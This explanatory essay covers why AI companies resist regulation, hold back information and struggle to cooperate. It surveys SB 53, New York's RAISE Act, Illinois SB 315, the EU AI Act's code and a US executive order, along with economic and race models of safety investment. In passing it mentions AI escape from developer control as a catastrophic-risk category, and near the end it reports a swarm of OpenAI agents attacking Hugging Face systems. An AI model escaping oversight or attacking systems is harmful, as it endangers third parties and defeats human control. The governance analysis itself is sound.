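# Why AI companies resist regulation, withhold information and struggle to cooperate, and how this shapes AI governance

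## What AI companies are asked to accept, disclose and agree on

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and promises through which governments and the public try to influence how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the current limit of capability. There are few of them. Independent experts drafted the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for the most advanced models, on the assumption that its duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

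Governments ask AI companies to accept rules that outsiders write and enforce, to disclose information, and to coordinate with rivals. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A California law, SB 53 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure would voluntarily share the work of finding and patching software vulnerabilities.

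### The basic concepts

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the person who takes it. The harms that worried California's legislators are mostly externalities, because most of the victims would be strangers to the company. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, not counting any fall in the value of shares. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

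Information asymmetry here means the gap between what a company knows about its models and what a regulator can find out. The developer runs the tests and holds the model weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Regulators often lack the staff to catch up. When the drafters of the EU chapter finished it in 2025, they complained that nobody at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had the job of tracking frontier AI development and working out its implications for the office. They wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

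In a collective action problem, everyone would be better off if everyone held back, but each party gains by not holding back. For example, two AI developers might both prefer that each spend another month testing before a release, but either could win customers by releasing while the other tests.

Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Technical fields seem especially prone to it, because many of the people who know enough to write the rules work for the companies those rules would bind.

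Two kinds of company document also recur. A safety framework is a company's published policy, covering all its frontier models, on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with one model, describing the model's tests, abilities and risks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drafted a sample safety framework, *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code and to a lesser extent on SB 53. Its headings, which are fairly typical of safety frameworks, include monitoring after release, independent external assessors, the contents of the report on each model, and who in the company is responsible for risk.

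### Three American state laws

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, protects unreleased model weights, uses third parties to assess risk, and handles the risks of models that it uses only internally. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card.

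The 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is cut to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit. Large developers also send the state, but not the public, a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, by default every three months. SB 53 exempts these summaries and the incident reports from California's public records law.

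New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, follows SB 53 closely, often word for word, and has the same two thresholds. Most of the differences make it a little stricter. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can also consider further reporting requirements, a power with no close counterpart in SB 53.

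According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the amendment cut the act's maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million. It also adopted California's revenue test to define large developers, replacing a definition based on computing power.

Illinois became the third state to pass such a law with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It keeps the same thresholds, along with New York's 72-hour deadline and its $1 million and $3 million penalties. It adds a requirement that, from 1 January 2028, each large developer hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict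 note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework, and on the quality of the developer's internal controls. The statute does not require the auditor to judge whether the model is safe to release or whether the framework is any good.

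The duty to publish a framework also starts in Illinois in 2028, while the filing requirement begins on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate them in those states and nationwide. That seems right, since a company with one compliance department will probably work to the shortest deadline and the strictest text. But no federal law backs the standard, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it.

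### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Since 2 August 2025, *Article 55* has required providers of these models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep both the model and the hardware it runs on adequately secure.

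These duties are broad, and the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose AI may sign to show that they comply with the Act, fills in the detail. Signatories of its safety chapter promise to write a framework that sorts risks into tiers, states what level of risk the company will accept and why, and describes the safeguards each tier would require. The framework must also estimate when the company expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, a forecast that no American state requires. The company must settle the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. One recital repeats the request for coordination in a mild form, encouraging signatories to share evaluation methods and infrastructure with each other.

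Signatories must also give the AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, gives the deadlines for reporting incidents as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

A company can decline to sign, but it must then show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, because the duties in Article 55 apply either way. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed.

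The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Commission can now demand information and access to models for evaluation, require safeguards, and request a restriction, withdrawal or recall. Its *Article 101* sets fines for intentional or negligent breaches at up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million, a hundred times New York's maximum for a repeat violation. But the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as its first choice, and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

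### The federal framework for access before release

The United States has no comparable federal statute. Trump's June 2026 order instead gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers can show the government their models early. The framework covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The threshold depends on a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives this role to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

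A developer that takes part gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government select together. The public release may come later. The order sets no penalty for staying out and expressly states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* nevertheless predicts that participation may come close to mandatory in practice, since a company that refuses risks national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. It also notes that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

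### Promises, disclosure and restriction

These instruments differ most in how much they limit what a company may do, and much of the argument about company behaviour depends on that difference.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise, to a government or to the public, that it can break without legal penalty. The best-known examples are the commitments that leading developers made at the White House in 2023. The federal access framework is also a voluntary commitment, at least as written.

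A disclosure law compels a company to publish or report certain facts but leaves it to decide what to build and when to release it. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as prescribing no particular standards and simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A company must also comply with the framework it publishes, so if the framework promises not to release a model above some level of danger, that promise becomes enforceable. But the company chooses what to promise and can change it later, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of caution, so a company could apparently comply by publishing a thin framework and following it. The New York and Illinois laws work the same way. Both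 ban companies from operating without a filed statement, but this amounts to less than a licence because the statement mostly covers ownership, addresses and contact details, and the specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus the fees owed.

A restrictive law limits what a company may build or release, regardless of what the company has promised. Of the five regimes, only the AI Act clearly does this, through the duty to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission's power to have a model taken off the market. But it does not require a company to get a permit before release.

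A company can therefore support one kind of obligation and oppose another without contradicting itself. For example, a developer that endorses SB 53 has accepted a duty to explain its practices and keep its commitments, which is much less demanding than letting a regulator block its next model.

Four explanations of why companies hold back dominate the debate. One is that testing, delay and disclosure cost the company money, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Another is that even a willing company may not act because it expects less careful rivals to take its customers and investors. Companies themselves usually say they object to particular rules, which they consider badly designed, premature or harmful. Some critics believe the largest developers do want regulation, so long as they can shape it to favor established companies.

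## The view that companies resist rules because they bear the cost

On this view, AI companies resist safety rules, as factories resist pollution rules, because the precautions cost them money and mostly protect other people. Even a careful, well-intentioned manager who counts only the company's own costs and benefits will turn down some precautions that are well worth taking for society as a whole.

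An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argued that developers could earn trillions of dollars from AI that automates the whole economy, but if that AI caused human extinction, no court would be left to hold them liable. The expert called this "privatized profits but socialized harms". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same point about more ordinary harms, adding that incentives to prevent harm are weakest when it is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make fake intimate images of another person, the victim suffers much of the harm.

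### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. One more test would halve that chance. The test costs $20 million to run and delays the release by three weeks, and each week of delay costs the company $50 million, so the total cost is $170 million.

Halving a 1% risk of $50 billion in harm reduces the expected harm by $250 million, so society comes out $80 million ahead if the company runs the $170 million test. But the company might bear only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, while strangers bear the rest. In that case the test is worth only $25 million to the company, so it skips the test. It also has a reason to oppose any law requiring the test, and on these figures it could rationally spend up to $145 million to defeat one.

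Most of the cost comes from the delay. If the company could run the same test alongside its other work, without moving the release date, it would pay $20 million for a benefit of $25 million and would run the test without a law. So if the cost view is right, companies should object much less to a disclosure law like SB 53 than to a rule that can delay a release. The example probably also understates society's gain. If some customers buy from a rival during the three weeks, the rival earns part of what the company loses, and that part is not a loss to society.

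### What liability changes

Liability law is the textbook remedy, because a company that must compensate everyone it harms bears the full cost of that harm. In the example, the company would run the test voluntarily once it expected to bear more than 68% of the harm. In practice, it may still expect to bear less than that for several reasons, even if the law makes it fully liable.

| The company's position | Value of the test to the company | Net result after paying $170m |
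|---|---|---|
| Bears 10% of the harm | $25m | −$145m |
| Bears 68% of the harm | $170m | 0 |
| Bears all of the harm | $250m | +$80m |
| Fully liable, but victims can prove only half of their losses | $125m | −$45m |
| Fully liable, but has only $20bn to pay with | $100m | −$70m |
| Fully liable, but believes the risk is 0.1%, not 1% | $25m | −$145m |

Causation and fault are hard to prove with AI. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper on AI legal services, points out that victims know much less than the provider about how an opaque system works, so they need technical experts and expensive litigation to prove their case. The paper also cites the economist Steven Shavell's argument that a party ignores any liability beyond what it owns, which economists call being "judgment-proof". The company in the example would need at least $34 billion in assets for full liability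 to make the test worthwhile.

Disagreement about the risk is also a problem for taxes. A Pigouvian tax charges a company for the harm it imposes on others. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that such a tax is inadequate when developers and the regulator disagree about the danger and the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial decide whether the system may go on the market. This is closer to drug approval than to any of the three American state laws.

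How many AI companies are judgment-proof is a factual question. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, took $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and asked which developers could pay that much themselves. He found it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft would be unable to, but thought many of the start-ups might be. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and his figures for the start-ups have dated quickly.)

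He nevertheless concluded that limited assets were not the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, and he puts more weight on the race for market share. He admits this is an intuition, but it seems reasonable. It counts against the idea that companies are careless because they are too poor to pay, but it is consistent with the broader cost view, since a company with $80 billion may still expect that no court will make it pay.

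Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), proposes copying the rules for nuclear power. Developers would be liable for certain catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what they could otherwise pay, and would have to carry insurance. This would address the difficulty of proving fault and the limits of developers' assets, but victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm.

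### Why a small industry can out-organise the public

Voters often don't insist on rules that would leave society better off. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. In the worked example, people outside the company gain $225 million from the test, which is about 66 cents for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Few people would study legislation for 66 cents, and each person gets the benefit whether or not they help to pass it. The company has $145 million at stake and can hire people to lobby full-time. Companies can also leave the lobbying to their rivals, but this is a smaller problem among a handful of frontier developers than among 340 million people.

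The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether a few people or many people bear the costs and receive the benefits. A safety rule for frontier AI puts its costs on a few companies and spreads its benefits over everyone. Wilson called the politics of such rules "entrepreneurial" because passing them usually takes a legislator, campaigner or journalist who can rouse the public, often helped by a scandal or disaster. The United States passed many such laws on car safety and pollution in the 1960s and 1970s.

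Concentrated costs give an industry an advantage, but it cannot always block legislation. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws. Companies may have more success with details that the public does not follow. The cut in New York's maximum penalties is consistent with this, although the cut alone does not show who asked for it.

### The evidence from news reports

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 patterns of "corporate capture", or ways in which AI companies influence regulation, in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. The researchers then searched 100 news articles for these patterns and found 249 instances.

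Seventy-five of the articles came from Reuters, from periods around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in the UK, South Korea and France. The other 25 came from a collection that the researchers had built up themselves. (The study's web summary by Birhane and colleagues describes all 100 as published around the four events, which is not quite right.)

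The most common patterns involved influencing public debate and evading the law. Evasion mostly consisted of companies disregarding laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour, or interpreting them in contentious ways. About half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers read as a justification for capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or that it amounts to red tape (15).

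A sample of news reports can show that companies use a tactic and what it looks like, but it is a poor guide to how often they use it, because reporters see public disputes and rarely see private meetings. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the researchers' own articles but in only 3% of the Reuters ones. The Reuters figure probably understates lobbying around the AI Act, since the same paper cites evidence that EU technology bills attract more corporate lobbying than any others. Lobbying registers and election filings are better sources on how much companies lobby and spend on elections.

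The count of 249 also depends heavily on judgment. Two researchers labelled each article independently. At first, they chose the same set of patterns for 21 articles, partly overlapping sets for 44 and entirely different sets for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to handle difficult material, but another team might well have reached a different total.

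More basically, the study cannot separate self-interest from sincere disagreement. One of its 27 patterns, "playing victim", covers public complaints about unfair rules, so a company could get that label whether or not its objection was sound. Copyright infringement breaks a rule, but it is not regulatory capture in the usual sense. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether any tactic changed a law. The study is still good evidence that large technology companies push against regulation in many ways.

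### The comparison with tobacco, drugs and oil

The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* opens with the claim that AI companies use techniques similar to those of Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil. The study only weakly supports this. Birhane and colleagues based their list of patterns partly on earlier research into those three industries, so they were bound to find some resemblance. They did not label articles about tobacco, oil or an industry with a better reputation for comparison. Most large industries lobby, hire former officials and pay for research, and a wind farm trade association would probably match several of the 27 patterns.

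Research that Birhane and colleagues cite found that tobacco companies sought higher-level laws to override stricter local ones and offered weak policies as substitutes for strong ones. AI has had comparable fights over federal pre-emption of state laws and over industry-led codes of conduct. But tobacco companies spent decades denying a harm that their own research had pointed to and that was already killing their customers, whereas leaders of AI companies have often spoken publicly about the dangers of their products. Trout's examples include an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation.

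Oil resembles frontier AI in who gets hurt, since climate damage falls largely on people who never bought the company's fuel. The drug industry may be the closest match because its products do a lot of good, their risks often emerge only through testing, and the developer runs most of the tests. It also illustrates Wilson's point about disasters, since thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects and deaths, became a turning point for drug regulation.

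### Customers, reputation and insurers

A company can suffer from the harm it causes even if nobody takes it to court, so the 10% in the worked example is too low for many harms, as critics of the cost view can reasonably say. Trout distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from those that hurt third parties. When a chatbot invents a refund policy, the business that bought the chatbot suffers, so developers compete to fix the problem without much need for a rule.

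Even then, companies may have too little incentive to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a provider that sells access to one AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. A safer model saves the agencies money, but they keep part of the saving when they bargain over fees, so the provider may invest too little in safety. Making the provider liable changes little, because it can recover the cost through its fees. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

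Concern for reputation also discourages companies from harming strangers, since a company that did so would lose customers and attract regulators. But AI companies partly share a reputation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the backlash hit every American nuclear operator, and only then did the industry set up a body to inspect its own plants. Trout expects a major AI accident to have similar effects. If so, each developer has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but is also tempted to cut corners itself because they would share the damage.

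Owners also fear losing the company and all its future profits. According to research that Trout cites, this fear can make a company more careful than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but less careful if the main threat is running out of money. In 2025, he thought many AI start-ups were in the second situation.

Insurers could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, but they do this least where the potential harm is greatest. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers have since become warier of AI in general. In July, Jergler (2026) reported in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that they appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation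 and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposed government measures to build up the market. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in October that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

The cost view therefore works best for harms that are large, rare and fall on strangers, and less well for the very worst harms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that a factory owner can live upwind of the smoke, but a catastrophe from advanced AI could harm every developer along with everyone else. Developers who expected to be harmed themselves would not take that risk merely because others would suffer too. They would have to think the risk was small, or that someone else would take it anyway.

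The view also can't explain, by itself, why some companies ask for rules. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*). A company that considered only the cost of its own tests and delays would have done neither. Anthropic may rate the risk higher than its rivals do, or it may expect to lose less from a delay that the law imposes on everyone.

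## The view that competition keeps willing companies from acting

On the competition view, companies don't act mainly because a developer that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't. Managers would accept more testing and slower releases if rivals did too, but they expect rivals won't. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

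If a company mainly fears its rivals, it should stop opposing a law that requires a test once that law covers them too. Under the cost view, a company minds only the direct cost of the test, so it would oppose the law even if the law also covered its rivals.

### Why the usual pressures may fail for AI

The standard statement of the view is *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper begins by explaining that most products are reasonably safe because customers, courts and regulators make it costly to sell dangerous ones. Drug companies also race to market, but these pressures have raised their industry's minimum safety standard to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

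Askell and colleagues gave several reasons why the same pressures may be weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, and waiting to see what goes wrong is a bad method if a failure could be irreversible. Developers may not be able to predict failures either, so an overconfident company can underinvest in safety without meaning to. They also cite the harm to third parties, regulators' shortage of technical knowledge, and companies' ability to move if one country's rules are strict. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company might gain an enormous advantage before customers or courts could react.

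Askell and colleagues' paper predates SB 53 and the EU AI Act, so its statement that there was little AI-specific regulation is out of date, but its account of competition is less dated. If being first is valuable, a company that spends less on safety improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut back too. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that being first may not be so valuable, since later entrants can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

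On this view, competition is a problem when it harms outsiders, but not in general. A price war leaves companies worse off than if they had all held back, but their customers benefit. Companies could also cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

### A game between two developers

Suppose companies A and B each choose between careful development, with full testing, and fast development. Each cell below gives A's payoff, then B's.

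| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A is fast | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B is careful, company A gets 4 points by going fast and 3 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 1 point by going fast and 0 by being careful. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go fast and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because even a company that was certain its rival would be careful would gain a point by going fast.

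Now suppose that a company that goes fast alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a regulator fines it or customers leave. If its rival is careful, a company now gets 3 by being careful and 2 by going fast, so when both are careful, neither has a reason to change. But if its rival goes fast, a company still gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast, so neither has a reason to change when both go fast. The outcome therefore depends on what each company expects the other to do.

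If A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful, being careful is worth 3*p* to A, and going fast is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Being careful is therefore the better choice for A if *p* is above 50%. Two companies that would both like to be careful can still end up racing if each thinks there is only a 40% chance that the other will be careful.

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation easier. High trust is a higher *p*. Each of the other four changes one of the payoffs, and in the modified game each can lower the amount of trust that a company needs:

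| Factor | Payoff it changes | Example of a change | Trust needed, down from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both careful | 3 rises to 4 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both fast | 1 falls to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low exposure | Careful against a fast rival | 0 rises to 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Fast against a careful rival | 2 falls to 1 | 33% |

With these numbers, giving a lone careful company half a point helps as much as taking a whole point from a lone fast one. Customers who pay more for safe products reduce what a company risks by being careful, while fines reduce what it gains by going fast. Trust and payoffs also affect each other, since a company can trust its rival more when it knows the rival has less to gain from racing.

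Industry bodies can change the payoffs too, but they seem to need outside help. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with Responsible Care, a similar scheme in the chemical industry that most observers consider less successful. They suggest the nuclear body may do better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter companies from racing, however large the loss would be. The same loss appears in every company's payoff, so it cancels out when a company compares waiting with racing. In the two-company game, this is strictly true only if the company is sure that its rival will race. Suppose that racing, by one company or both, takes a further 10 points from each company's original payoff. A company facing a fast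 rival loses the 10 points either way, so it may as well race. But a company facing a careful rival loses them only if it races. It should therefore be careful if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival will be. A company that races anyway must have almost no trust in its rival, or think the catastrophe much less likely or less harmful than these payoffs assume.

### Models of a race

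*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses any safety level *s* from 0 to 1, rather than just "careful" or "fast". The team with the highest capability minus *s* builds the AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

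The winner of a successful race gets 1, and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* ("enmity") measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins and sets its safety level to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is therefore highest when the race is close. With *e* = 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% risk and a lead of 1 means none.

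Less enmity always lowers the risk. So does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. More teams usually raise it. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 1.5:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
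| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, and ignorance is safest in every row. A team that learns it has a big lead can at most take full precautions, but a team that learns it has a narrow lead may drop nearly all of them. More knowledge isn't always worse, though, because when enmity is low and skill isn't too important, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

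This seems to conflict with Askell and colleagues' view that transparency helps companies cooperate. But they mean information about a company's intentions and actions, whereas Armstrong and colleagues describe information about how far ahead a company is. A company could in principle let an auditor confirm that it runs its safety tests without telling rivals how good its next model is.

A company may find it hard to warn of a danger without also revealing how advanced it is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests to a rival that the developer is ahead, and the rival may speed up in response. In this model, the most advanced developers have the most to lose from a warning, so they stay silent more often. But a model by Fudenberg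 and Koh, cited in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), implies that two companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when they can hide their capabilities from each other. The theory doesn't settle how much rivals should know.

Companies could reduce enmity by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the Armstrong model a pledge by every company to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner gives away half, and the companies value the donations as highly as their own profits, the pledge halves the effective enmity. This would cut the risk for two fully informed teams in the table above from 52% to 30%. The pledge would take effect only once every competitor had signed, so no company would risk being the only one bound by it.

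### What rewards and penalties can do

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) presents an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy has done better, rather than working out their best move. In the model, unsafe developers are faster and spend nothing on precautions, but they risk losing everything in a disaster.

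If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is above about 78%, developers learn to be safe without any help. When it is below about 33%, they do better as a group by being unsafe, and they learn to be unsafe. Between those two levels, they would do better if they were all safe, but copying one another leads most of them to be unsafe.

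Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to penalise unsafe rivals or reward safe ones. A developer could penalise a rival by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, and could reward one by sharing knowledge or staff. In the middle zone, penalties reduced unsafe behaviour under a wider range of conditions than rewards did. But in the low-risk zone, very effective penalties also suppressed fast development that was worth the risk, while rewards did not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that penalties may work better once the danger is clearly high.

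In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so the 33% line is not a guide to how much risk society should accept.

The model also gives some reason to doubt that companies will learn to trust each other through repeated dealings. Askell and colleagues are fairly hopeful that they will, because a company that expects to deal with a rival again has a reason not to betray it now. But when Han and colleagues added developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move, the outcome did not change. The race they modelled has a finish line and a very large prize. Retaliation might work better if AI development has no finish line, which Askell and colleagues think is possible.

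Gan's model is closer to the current industry. In it, three companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power spent on capability research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

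These figures depend heavily on the inputs. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition at the level that would make companies race that fast. So we can't learn from the model whether competition drives real companies. If it does, the model suggests that a common rule would be worth far more than one company's restraint.

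Gan also separates the contest for commercial leadership from each company's disregard for the danger it creates for the others. The contest explains about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the risk at full speed is 75%, and 44% if it is 25%. Even in a model that makes competition as strong as it needs to be, this disregard explains a large share of the extra risk.

### Amodei's "race to the top"

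Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies safer, through what he calls a "race to the top". A company that builds AI carefully can publish safety methods for others to adopt. Its responsible practices can also attract talented people, and rivals then feel pressure to match those practices.

He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. In the two-company game, such recruits and customers would raise the payoff of a lone careful company and lower that of a lone fast one.

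Amodei doesn't deny that there is a race to the bottom. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress and warned that commercial incentives could make AI's risks more acute. He also admits that his strategy has a built-in tension, because a company that leads gains influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

So far, the evidence that recruits change rivals' behaviour is mostly Amodei's own account. Better evidence would be a dated record of who adopted each safety practice, showing that rivals followed soon after the first company and before any law required it. Hiring data or internal messages from the rivals would help show why they followed. The spread of expensive practices would be stronger evidence than the spread of cheap ones, which a company might copy just for good publicity.

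Embedded evaluators may be one example. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside assessors access to its systems and staff similar to an employee's. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that, according to Amodei, advocated similar steps. The timing fits his theory, but the government was involved, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Either could explain the companies' interest, even if recruits had no influence.

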